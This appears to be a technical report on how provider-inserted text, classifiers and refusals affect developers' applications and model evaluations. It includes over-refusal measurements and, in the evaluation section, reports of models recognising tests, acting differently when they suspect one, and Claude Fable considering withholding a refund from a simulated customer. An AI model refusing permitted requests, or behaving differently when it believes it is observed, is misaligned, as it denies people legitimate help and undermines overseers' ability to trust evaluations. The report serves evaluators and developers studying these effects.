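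The weak assumption in the 22 percent estimate is that refusals are independent from step to step. Refusals often depend on the subject, so a few tasks may trigger many while most trigger none. At the extreme, if 0.5 percent of tasks triggered a refusal at every step and the rest never did, only 0.5 percent of runs would be affected. The real figure is probably between 0.5 and 22 percent. If half of retries succeed, the 22 percent falls to about 12, but a request that a classifier has blocked usually fails again.

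A refusal in the middle of a task can be worse than one at the start. An agent that handles a shop's returns might refund a customer for weedkiller and then refuse to arrange its collection. Someone then has to work out which steps the agent completed, because running the whole task again could refund the customer twice.

### Failures that developers blame on added text

Developers have also attributed several faults to text that OpenAI adds to their requests. In most cases, their evidence that the fault exists is stronger than their evidence that the added text causes it.

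| Failure | What is demonstrated | What is only asserted |
|---|---|---|
| The model rejects newer facts that the developer supplies | Some models repeat or defer to an inserted cutoff date | The cutoff makes them reject retrieved documents |
| The model gives the wrong day for the customer's time zone | The wrong day appears when the developer attaches a search tool | How many models and applications this affects |
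| Code and tables lose their formatting | GPT-5 avoids Markdown by default on the API | The inserted message causes this, as opposed to training |
| The model credits the customer with the developer's files | Replies mention files "you uploaded" | The wording of OpenAI's file-search tool causes this |
| The prompt cache fails at midnight UTC | A change early in a request prevents reuse of what follows | OpenAI's inserted date has this effect |

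### Cutoff dates and retrieved facts

An inserted cutoff date can conflict with newer documents in the same request. If the shop supplies its 2026 price list but an inserted sentence gives 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the model might distrust the list. *TO OPENAI* lists refusals of this kind among the damage but gives no example. The GPT-5.4 users who got a wrong cutoff date had better evidence, but they were asking the model to recall facts from its training rather than read a document.

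The inserted sentence can also spoil the output in a simpler way. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a developer's system message ended with an instruction to repeat "this" without stopping. GPT-4o mini repeated OpenAI's sentence about the model's training data until it reached the output limit. The sentence evidently came right after the developer's text, so the model treated it as the text to repeat.

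A company had been using GPT-4o to translate documents for six months when the model began to return the same statement whatever text it was sent. The statement, sometimes in the target language, was that the training data went up to October 2023. The company's system message told the model to translate "the following text" and ended in a colon. OpenAI had probably added its own sentence after the colon, and the model apparently translated that instead of the company's document.

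### Tomorrow's date

The time-zone fault has the best evidence. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a test at about 10:40 p.m. on August 13 in Bogotá, when it was already August 14 in UTC. The developer instructions gave the local date and time, and the user asked for today's date. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly. When the developer attached OpenAI's web search tool to the same request, the model answered August 14, even though it didn't run a search.

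Attaching the tool raised the input from 61 to 4,497 tokens. When the developer asked the model about other dates in its input, it quoted a sentence giving August 14 as the current date. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence by itself, but the developer's request didn't mention August 14 or UTC, and the wrong date appeared only when the tool was attached. The added text almost certainly caused the error.

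The developer tried to correct the date in several ways, including:

- stating that the developer's date was authoritative
- repeating it after the user's message
- adding the UTC offset
- giving the tool the user's time zone

None of them worked. The last failure is the most surprising, since OpenAI provides a setting for exactly that information.

A fault like this makes the model give the wrong date for as many hours a day as the customer's local time differs from UTC. In Bogotá, five hours behind UTC, the model gives the next day's date from 7 p.m. to midnight. On the US west coast in winter, it does so for eight hours. In time zones ahead of UTC, it gives the previous day's date early in the day. A developer testing the application in London in January would not see the problem, because local time there is the same as UTC.

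The developer also reported finding next-day dates in live reminders and plan titles, although the customers' devices had the right time.

### Lost code blocks and tables

Markdown marks a block of code with lines of backticks, and a chat window needs them to preserve the code's line breaks and indentation. Without them, the window may run the lines together. Indentation is part of a Python program, so a customer who copies Python code displayed this way gets code that doesn't run.

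In *Issues rendering markdown format when model was set to 'gpt-5-nano'*, a developer who switched from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 nano found that code and equations began to arrive as plain text or with inconsistent formatting. Dartmouth College had the same problem in its chat service, and its *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* suggests a system prompt to restore the formatting. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a developer who had tried two such prompts called the inconsistent results "the main blocker" to using GPT-5 in production. Another developer restored tables by including an example table in the instructions.

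OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* confirms that GPT-5 doesn't use Markdown by default on the API, because some applications can't display it. The guide also warns that a model may gradually stop following a Markdown instruction in a long conversation, and suggests repeating the instruction every three to five user messages.

The guide doesn't explain whether the default comes from the inserted message, training or both. The text that GPT-5 recited discourages Markdown, so developers had reason to blame it. But one participant in the *TO OPENAI* thread suspected that OpenAI had also trained the model to write plain text on the API. If so, removing the message might change little.

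Some complaints may have other causes. When an engineer used GPT-5 to transcribe scanned pages, it kept losing superscripts and subscripts, which can change the meaning of a formula. Another user thought the model probably couldn't distinguish them in the image, in which case no formatting instruction would fix the problem.

### Files the customer never uploaded

A developer can store reference documents with OpenAI and let the model search them. *Assistant referring to "the files uploaded" in the vector store* describes a customer-service assistant built this way. The developer wanted it to answer from general knowledge when the documents didn't help, but it told customers that the files they had uploaded covered a different subject from the one they had asked about.

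A customer of the garden shop who got this reply could reasonably wonder which files the shop had, and would not get an answer that the model could have given. The reply is in effect a hedge, though it may have nothing to do with caution.

Another user in the thread blamed OpenAI's added text, which reportedly describes the files as the user's. A reply in *How to make AI aware of filenames and file count* makes the same claim. The explanation fits the symptom well, but neither user published a comparison with different wording. Simple, clear instructions can apparently help, since they solved the problem for another developer in the first thread. A third suggested sending each answer to a small model to delete any mention of files, which requires an extra request for every reply.

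### Does the date break the prompt cache?

A model has to process every token in a request before it can answer. Prompt caching saves the results for the beginning of a request, called the prefix, so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse them. On most of its models since GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save a prefix and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it.

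*TO OPENAI* claims that the inserted date breaks "EVERYONE'S" cache at midnight UTC. OpenAI's caching documentation supports part of this claim, since the hidden system message comes first in the prefix and a change anywhere in the prefix prevents reuse of what follows. Willison found that GPT-5 receives the current date, but the documentation doesn't mention a date in the hidden message. If OpenAI places the date after the cached part, the date change doesn't affect the cache. The thread includes no measurements from before or after midnight.

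Even if the claim is correct, the cost is usually small. Suppose an application sends 1,000 requests a day, evenly spaced, with the same 10,000-token prefix. Saving the prefix once and reusing it 999 times costs

$$1.25 + 999 \times 0.1 = 101.15$$

times the price of processing it once without a cache. If the application has to save it again at midnight, the total rises to 102.3, or about 1 percent more. A small shop may lose nothing at all. OpenAI doesn't cache prefixes shorter than 1,024 tokens on these models, and by default it guarantees to keep longer ones for only 30 minutes after their last use. The most exposed developers are those who pay 2.5 times the normal price to keep a prefix for 12 hours. If they save it at 6 p.m. UTC, they could lose half of that time.

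Developers can do far more damage by adding the time to their own prompts. In *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, the share of input tokens that came from the cache fell from 40 percent to zero because the application's system prompt had started to include the time to the second, which made every request unique. The developer had first suspected OpenAI's newer API, but replacing the exact time with "Evening" fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that other customers have broken their caches by putting a timestamp early in the request.

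### When only the preface changes

Most of these reports come from developers who could not remove OpenAI's text and compare the results. Experiments that change only the text before the user's request are better evidence that such text matters.

An early case was Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that came with a default system prompt. Users complained of false refusals, which Meta thought could result from overly broad instructions to be cautious. In August 2023, Meta recommended no longer using the prompt by default and kept it only as an example. Developers who removed it could reduce refusals without retraining the model. They could also see the text they were deleting, which OpenAI's API customers normally can't.

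*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of three system prompts on models that accept audio. In each of its 3,000 recordings, someone makes a request that sounds harmful, but background noise, such as kitchen or video game sounds, shows that it is harmless. Three people judged 95 percent of a sample of the recordings harmless in context. Across 12 models, average over-refusal rates ranged from 17.8 percent for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2 percent for Gemini 2.5.

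The first prompt told the model to answer directly and briefly, the second to understand the request carefully before answering, and the third to follow strict ethical guidelines and politely refuse anything that would violate them. The third prompt generally produced the most refusals, up to 100 percent. The second produced more refusals than the first in some models and fewer in others. The prompts had little effect on MiMo-Audio. A developer who adds a general safety warning as a precaution may therefore cause more refusals, but the size of the increase depends on the model.

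A preface can also reduce over-refusal. When Yang and colleagues told models to describe the background, identify the request and infer the speaker's intent before answering, GPT-Audio's over-refusal rate fell from 43 to 18 percent and Gemini 3's from 31 to 5 percent. This comparison covered only harmless recordings, so the models may also have become more willing to answer harmful ones.

The safety prompt in this test was an explicit instruction to refuse. The text providers are known to add is milder, so adding a date is a better test of whether an irrelevant line can change the output.

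### Dates that should not matter

Several open-weight models insert the date through a chat template, the code that arranges messages before the model reads them. When Llama 3.1's template began adding a knowledge cutoff and the current date by default, yuchenlin asked in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* whether this was intended. Another user complained of "massive headaches". Because developers can edit this template, researchers can change the date without changing anything else.

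*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on questions whose answers don't depend on the date, while varying the date in the system prompt across all of 2024. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7.8 on grade-school maths and 4.8 on programming. The largest gap was 14.4 points, for gpt-oss-120b in maths. Longer answers seem more sensitive to the date because a different word near the beginning can change everything after it.

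These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, so they exaggerate what a developer would see from one day to the next. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open-weight models on four tests, using ordinary dates picked at random from 2024 to 2026. Scores typically changed by about 2 points between two dates. A median of 6.6 percent of individual answers switched between right and wrong, but these switches mostly cancelled out in the scores. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of answers.

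An unchanged average score doesn't help a customer who gets wrong advice about a pesticide from a shop's bot that gave the right advice the day before. Wording changed more often than correctness. Depending on the model, 38 to 81 percent of answers differed between two dates, and answer length changed by an average of 5 to 27 percent. A program that looks for an exact phrase could fail even if the new answer is equally good.

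A date can also cause refusals, though apparently only in some models. Zahran and colleagues searched all years from 0 to 9999 for the dates that changed outputs most. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.5 points lower on a general knowledge test when given a date in the year 3846, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 20.8 points lower on an instruction-following test when given one in 1963. The researchers traced most of the Llama losses to refusals. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. An application is unlikely to send these dates by accident, and January 1, 1970, a common result of a misconfigured clock, did no more harm than an ordinary date.

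The models may be sensitive to almost any change in the text before the question, not just to the date. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reworded the system prompt in six ways, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied as much as it had with the date. The date should matter more in tasks that involve time. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found that changing the date altered the economic forecasts of every model they tested.

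In December 2023, Willison (2023) posted the results of a test in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers to a programming task when the system prompt gave the month as December instead of May. The average length was 4,086 for December and 4,298 for May, a difference of about 5 percent, with 477 answers for each month. The test can't confirm some users' guess that the model had learned to slow down before the holidays, because it compared only two months, and the results above suggest that almost any two dates may produce different answers.

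Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no seasonal pattern in accuracy. The typical correlation between a model's score and the time of year was 0.02, and a date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's. The study isn't a direct replication, because it measured accuracy in other models rather than the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, but it makes a general December effect unlikely.

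### The missing experiment

So far, no controlled study has isolated the effect of an actual inserted message on an application. In the closest work, a smaller test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 the same multiple-choice questions every day from December 3 to 9, 2025, and let OpenAI supply the date. Scores on one set of hard science questions varied by up to 4 points over the week. The researchers ran each day's test twice and got identical scores both times, so random variation is an unlikely explanation, but a change on OpenAI's servers between days is harder to rule out. The test also had no condition without the message, and it covered only the date, not the rules about formatting, length or tone.

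Outside researchers can't run that missing condition on OpenAI's API because they can't switch the message off. They could run gpt-oss on their own computers with and without the text that GPT-5 recited, and count how many of a shop's requests fail in each case. The result would apply to GPT-6.2 only if it responds to the text as gpt-oss does.

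## Effects on evaluations

Text that only the provider can switch off is a particular problem for people who test models. Evaluation results are comparable only if the models receive the same input and their answers are scored the same way. If the provider adds the current date to every request, a model tested in March and its successor tested in September receive different inputs. In the experiments by Zahran and colleagues, changing only the date typically moved scores by about 2 points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

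An inserted date affects an evaluation more when the task involves time. The scheduling agent in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* had to work out the next suitable date from saved search results. If the results date from February 6, the right answer might be February 9. A model that goes by an inserted date of February 12, as GPT-5 mini did, will reject that answer, even if its reasoning is sound. The developer complained that the test now partly measured how models resolve conflicting dates, which was not the agent's task in production.

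### A vending machine in August 2026

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, ran into the same conflict in September 2025. It is known for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. The published score is an average of five runs.

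The post *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* by Andon Labs quoted GPT-5 mini's reasoning during its tests. The simulation gave the date as August 10, 2026, but OpenAI gave it as September 17, 2025. The model noted the conflict and decided that it could proceed but should ask the user whether to simulate a start in August 2026. It then reasoned that the simulation "seems simplified" because suppliers would accept payment by bank details and deliver to storage. It also noted a $2 daily fee that "the simulation will automatically deduct".

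Andon Labs speculated that OpenAI had added the date to address a safety risk, and asked the company to find a solution that would still let the public run evaluations. The excerpts are good evidence that the date revealed the simulation to GPT-5 mini. They don't show how often this happened or whether it changed the model's profits. The model might also have recognised such a simple business as a simulation without the date, but Andon Labs could not remove the date to find out.

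One commenter suggested replacing the date in the test with the current date. Andon Labs replied that it then couldn't repeat the same test on later models. The replacement would also fail quickly in a year-long simulation, because the simulated date would be ahead of the real one from the second day.

Another commenter asked whether newer models would recognise any fixed date as false, since they would know about later events. Andon Labs avoids this by using a future date, which is why it chose August 2026. But a future date is certain to conflict with any date the provider inserts. August 2026 has also now passed, so a model trained on more recent news could recognise the date as false.

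A commenter who apparently worked at OpenAI offered to look into a setting that would override the date, but later said that the API team had other priorities. Others doubted that a setting would be enough, because any hidden web searches the provider ran would return results from today's internet, whatever date the evaluator chose. One commenter added that a deployed model can usually look up the date online, so a model with no internet access, or with an unconvincing imitation of next year's internet, has reason to suspect a test.

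### Whether models act differently in a test

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or to score it. A transcript's score s is the share of the answers that point to a test. The researchers then calculated

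$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Style accounts for some of this. Whichever model did the judging, real conversations with Claude looked more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models.

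Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task. They did not measure whether models behave differently when they identify a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about tests. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom's finding that models which mention a test often behave more safely. That finding is only a correlation, and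 the most suspicious-looking prompts might cause both the remarks and the safer behavior.

However, the same summary reports that Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that detecting a test was only weakly linked to behaving differently in open models, although it examined the behaviour of only one model in depth. A high AUROC is therefore a reason to check whether a test misleads, but not proof that it does. Still, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

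A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) gives the example of Claude Fable, which considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. Tests may therefore have made Fable look worse than it would elsewhere, even if they made Sonnet 4.5 look better. Measured over-refusal rates could likewise be too high or too low. A lone question about killing a Python process looks like a safety test, and a model that responded with extra caution would refuse more often than it does in real applications. The experiments above don't establish how large that effect would be.

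One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Andon Labs copies the history of a real business that an AI has been running, then continues from that point in simulation. Petersson reports that agents showed far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In one case, a listener asked Gemini, which was running a real radio station, to play a song associated with Nazi marches, and it did. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

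A copy made today also starts with today's date, so it would at first match any date the provider inserts. If an evaluator reused the copy next year, the two dates would conflict again.

### The model or the service

A commenter on the Andon Labs post asked whether evaluators still assume they are testing a model when they may be testing "black box software". An evaluation can measure the trained model or the whole access path, and the right choice depends on who needs the result.

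A developer choosing a service needs to know about the access path, because customers will get whatever comes out of it. A researcher comparing two training methods needs the model alone, since a filter or an inserted message could hide the difference between the methods. If a classifier blocks a share b of harmless requests, and the model refuses a share r of those that reach it, the share of harmless requests that fail is

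$$F = b + (1-b)\,r$$

Suppose Service A's classifier blocks 4 percent of harmless requests and its model refuses 1 percent of the rest. Service B has no classifier, and its model refuses 5 percent. The total failure rates are 4.96 and 5 percent, so the garden shop would have no reason to prefer either service on this measure. To a researcher comparing only the models, A's seems to refuse a fifth as often as B's. That comparison is unreliable because A's model never received the blocked requests and might have refused many of them.

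Filters can also make it unclear how well a test score reflects a model's ability. If a filter blocks 10 of 100 biology questions and the model answers 81 of the other 90 correctly, the service scores 81 percent. Without the filter, the model might score about 90 percent, or less if the blocked questions were harder than the rest.

To test a model separately from its provider's safeguards, a researcher can run an open-weight model locally or ask the provider for access without them. Published comparisons of proprietary models often lack such access. RefusalBench measured models as served through particular access paths. The Safety Index combines proprietary services with open-weight models run without filters, so its ranking is more useful for choosing a service than for studying the effects of training.

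Leaving the provider's text in place made the scheduling agent's test less like production, because the inserted date matches the search results in production but not the saved results used in the test. The developer would normally have left the text in place, since the goal was to test the access path.

### A new system under an old name

A model's name identifies where to send a request but doesn't specify everything that handles it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists system prompts, misuse classifiers, settings and hardware among the parts a provider can change without changing the name. If a second team can't reproduce a published refusal rate, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake, the methods differed or the system changed.

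For example, an evaluator sends 1,000 harmless questions to a model in March and counts 20 refusals. In June the provider tightens a classifier, which now blocks another 30 of the questions. The failure rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, although the model's parameters are the same. If the provider inserts an instruction to be brief, a score that depends on how many details an answer covers could similarly fall. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with and without certain safeguards, and their scores on Terminal-Bench differed by 3.7 points, which gives some idea of how large these effects might be.

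*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests to an API.

Using a dated model name doesn't guarantee that every answer comes from the same configuration. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, and recorded the "fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. A GPT-4o version dated May 2024 had the fewest different codes, with 37, while a dated version of GPT-4.1 had 163. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, so many of them may reflect hardware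 changes that hardly affect the answers. It has also marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

Chauvin and colleagues have a more direct method. They send a model the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods:

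$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and the two terms are token i's average log probability in each period. To test whether S is too large to be due to chance, the method shuffles the measurements between the periods many times and recalculates S each time. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

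Researchers monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and found nine likely changes among 14 endpoints at one hosting company, Fireworks, and 11 among 71 at another, Chutes. Their method doesn't identify the cause of a change, and it needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter return. It would also probably miss a stricter biology filter, since its prompt, the letter "x", is unlikely to trigger one.

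### What to record

Evaluators can't prevent these changes, but they can record enough to show readers what they tested. When NIST, the US standards agency, called for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, followed with more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). The table combines the network's main recommendations with details that matter for inserted text and refusals.

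| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Date | When each run started and ended, in UTC, and any date set inside the test |
| Endpoint | Provider, API and exact model version |
| Developer instructions | The full text and its position in the request, or a note that there were none |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, verbosity, output limit and attached tools |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and whether the request allowed a fallback |
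| Repeated runs | The number of runs, the days they took place and the spread of scores |
| Outcomes | Separate counts of blocks, refusals by the model, fallbacks, partial answers and technical errors |
| Recognition of the test | How many transcripts mention a test or simulation |

The record should include the provider even for open-weight models, because different hosts can serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. The last row gives only a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

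Counting outcomes separately goes further than the International Network's glossary, which defines refusals as cases where a model declines a task "due to safeguards". That wording could cover both a classifier's block and a refusal the model learned in training. On Anthropic's API, the stop reason distinguishes the two. If an API doesn't provide this information, the evaluator should record the cause as unknown instead of attributing every failure to the model.

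Repeated runs are more informative when they take place on different days. Ten runs in one afternoon share the same inserted date and probably the same filters, so their average can look precise and still be unrepresentative. If scores vary with a standard deviation of σ_d between days and σ_r between runs on the same day, the standard error of an average over D days and N runs in total, with the same number each day, is

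$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{N}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between days (σ_d) and 1 point between runs on the same day (σ_r), ten runs on one day give a standard error of about 2.0 points. Spreading the ten runs evenly over five days reduces it to about 0.9 at the same cost. But if the provider makes a lasting change on the third day, the average will mix results from the old and new systems. The evaluator should also publish each day's score, and keep the full inputs and outputs so that others can recount the refusals.

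## Controls for developers and the dispute over provider defaults

A developer who keeps full inputs and outputs can use them to fix an application as well as evaluate a model. The developer can't change the provider's training, filters or inserted text, but can change the instructions, API settings, code that handles replies, or model.

### Stating the purpose and audience

A model on the API has little information about the application it serves unless the developer provides it. If the garden shop's instructions only ask for helpful answers, the model has to judge a question about killing ants with no indication that it comes from a customer of a shop that sells ant bait. The developer could improve the instructions by explaining that the customers are home gardeners and the shop sells legal pest-control products, and by asking for a suitable product and its safety precautions. A company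 that builds software for vets would explain that its users need exact doses.

This helps most when a request is ambiguous. It can't override the provider's safety rules, which rank higher in the chain of command, and it can even increase refusals. In RefusalBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more benign biology prompts when the developer instructions described the user as a qualified researcher.

The instructions can also control where caveats go. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 gives an example that names a senior business audience, limits the answer to 400 words, and asks for the conclusion first, then the reasoning, then the caveats.

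OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has a blunter instruction for agents that stop too often to ask for approval. It forbids "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows, or safety/compliance checklists due to hypothetical risk". If the shop copied this, warnings about gloves might disappear from its descriptions of watering cans, but also from those of concentrated weedkiller. In the GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI advises developers to keep words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement. For example, the shop could tell the model to include a safety warning only when the product's label has one.

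### Old instructions and new models

Instructions that corrected one model's habits can cause problems in the next. OpenAI described GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as concise and direct by default. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, tended towards detailed answers with lists, tables and Markdown. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* on November 18 that the newest version writes more concisely and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise".

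Suppose the shop added those two words in September to shorten GPT-6 Astra's answers. With GPT-6.2 Astra, they may shorten answers that are already brief, and a reply about weedkiller may leave out the dilution ratio. The shop could easily mistake this for caution about chemicals and add text about safety, when it only needs to delete the two words.

Provencher, who works on developer experience at OpenAI, argues in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that developers have accumulated bloated instructions from steering earlier models. *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) quotes Provencher as warning that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped". GPT-6 Astra can also be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking those files for anything that might affect its behaviour. For GPT-5.5,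 the company advised starting again with the smallest prompt that does the job and testing each addition on representative examples.

Starting again makes sense, though OpenAI's guides don't report how much it improves results. They also include many sample prompts, some several paragraphs long, to correct the new models' habits. Developers still have to find out which instructions their application needs.

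GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask for clarification, and GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. This matters especially for jobs that run unattended. For such cases, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. That instruction would suit the shop's overnight job.

OpenAI also suggests asking the model to quote the instruction that made it pause, and to separate what the instruction requires from the model's interpretation of it. This could help the shop find a bad line in its own files. It is less likely to expose the provider's text, since Willison found it very hard to get GPT-5 to reveal the details of its hidden prompt. A model can also explain its behaviour incorrectly, so the developer should test the suspected line by deleting it and running the request again.

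### Format, length and date

Some requirements work better as settings than as prompt instructions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends using Structured Outputs instead of describing the fields in the prompt, and controlling length with the API's verbosity setting, which is "medium" by default. The effect of a setting can vary by model, and OpenAI notes that "low" shortens answers proportionally more in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4. If an exact limit matters, the developer should state it as a number of words or sections.

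OpenAI's newer Decisions API may suit the overnight job. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it has been generally available since October 22 and returns typed answers to questions about text and images. The shop would therefore get a one-word label without a friendly preamble, but would still have to test whether the API correctly labels reviews that describe dying slugs.

Stating the local date doesn't always work. The developer in Bogotá tried several ways to correct the date that came with OpenAI's search tool, and all of them failed. It is safer to calculate dates outside the model. For example, the shop's own software can work out that a parcel will arrive on Thursday, August 13, and put that date in the request, so the model only has to repeat it.

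### Detecting a failure and handing it over

When a request fails, the shop's code must first determine whether retrying would help. Since September 2026, OpenAI has used different error codes for traffic that rises too quickly and for a temporarily overloaded model. The code should wait and retry after either error, but retrying seldom helps after a block or refusal. If the reply passes those checks, the code should still confirm that the reply contains a permitted label or all the required fields.

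OpenAI has added two tools that can help explain a block or refusal:

- Developers can request moderation scores for both the input and the output, which arrive with the model's answer.
- A safety dashboard shows blocked requests, using identifiers that developers send for their end users.

A high violence score for the question about ants would suggest that its wording looks harmful to a classifier, but it wouldn't prove that the wording caused the refusal, because the scores come from a separate moderation model. A GPT-6 Astra conversation may also stop because OpenAI monitors agents for signs of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) and can halt a conversation for review.

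The application can then pass the request to an employee or another service. If the first service fails on 3 percent of harmless requests and a second one answers four-fifths of those, only 0.6 percent would still fail. But an automatic handover also passes on the harmful requests that the first model rightly refused. If the second model complies with half of those, the shop loses half of the first model's protection. It could limit the automatic handover to familiar subjects, such as pests that its products treat, and send everything else to staff.

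### When to rerun the tests

The shop can check all of these measures with a set of real, harmless requests. It should rerun the set whenever it changes the model or the instructions, and sometimes when it has changed neither, because the provider can change a model without renaming it. On September 25, 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault that had impaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept the models' names and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations.

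The name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it changes more often. OpenAI updated it three times between June and October 2026 and recommends other model names for production applications.

Developers may have to build these tests themselves. In June, OpenAI announced it was retiring its Evals platform, which it had offered for this purpose. GPT-6.2 also doesn't return log probabilities, so developers can't detect changes in it with Chauvin and colleagues' inexpensive method.

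### Comparing two sets of instructions

Suppose the shop wants to know whether shorter instructions that name the audience work better than its old ones. It takes 200 harmless questions from customers and sends each one twice, once with each version. An employee who doesn't know which version produced a reply marks it as usable or failed. Refusals, missing details and broken formats all count as failures. The results might look like this:

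| | New version usable | New version failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version usable** | 175 | 3 |
| **Old version failed** | 12 | 10 |

The old instructions failed on 22 questions (11 percent) and the new ones on 13 (6.5 percent). The 185 questions with the same result under both versions don't affect the difference. It depends on the b = 12 questions that only the new version handled and the c = 3 that only the old one did. With n = 200 questions, the difference and its standard error are

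$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.045 \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} \approx 0.019$$

The 95 percent confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, so the new version reduces failures by between about 0.8 and 8.2 percentage points. If the shop had tested each version on a different 200 questions and got the same totals, the interval would run from about −1 to 10 points, so the new version might be worse. Using the same questions helps because the hardest ones count against both versions.

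Another way to check the result is to treat each of the 15 changes as a coin toss. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5 percent of the time, so this result is reasonable evidence for the new version. If only five results had changed, all in its favour, the evidence would not have met the usual 5 percent standard.

The shop should alternate the two versions on the same day, so that both get the same inserted date and filters. It should also read the three replies that got worse. If all three concern pesticide doses, the old instructions may be better despite their higher failure rate. If the programmer tries ten versions and keeps the best, some of that version's lead will be luck, so the shop needs a second set of questions to confirm it. The shop should also include some harmful requests, as in any test of over-refusal.

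### Running an open-weight model

A developer who runs an open-weight model controls nearly the whole access path. They can read and edit every word of the input, set any date, leave out filters and postpone updates. This control would have removed the date conflict for the scheduling agent that had to stay on February 6.

Switching to an open-weight model would not remove refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused more of the hardest health prompts than any other model tested in Health-ORSC-Bench. The developer would also have to run the hardware or pay a host, and the host may add its own filters.

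Responsibility for handling harmful requests also moves to the developer. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for safety reasoning, which developers could use as part of a replacement for the provider's filters. A small team may reasonably prefer a provider that handles harmful requests for it, even if some requests fail without explanation.

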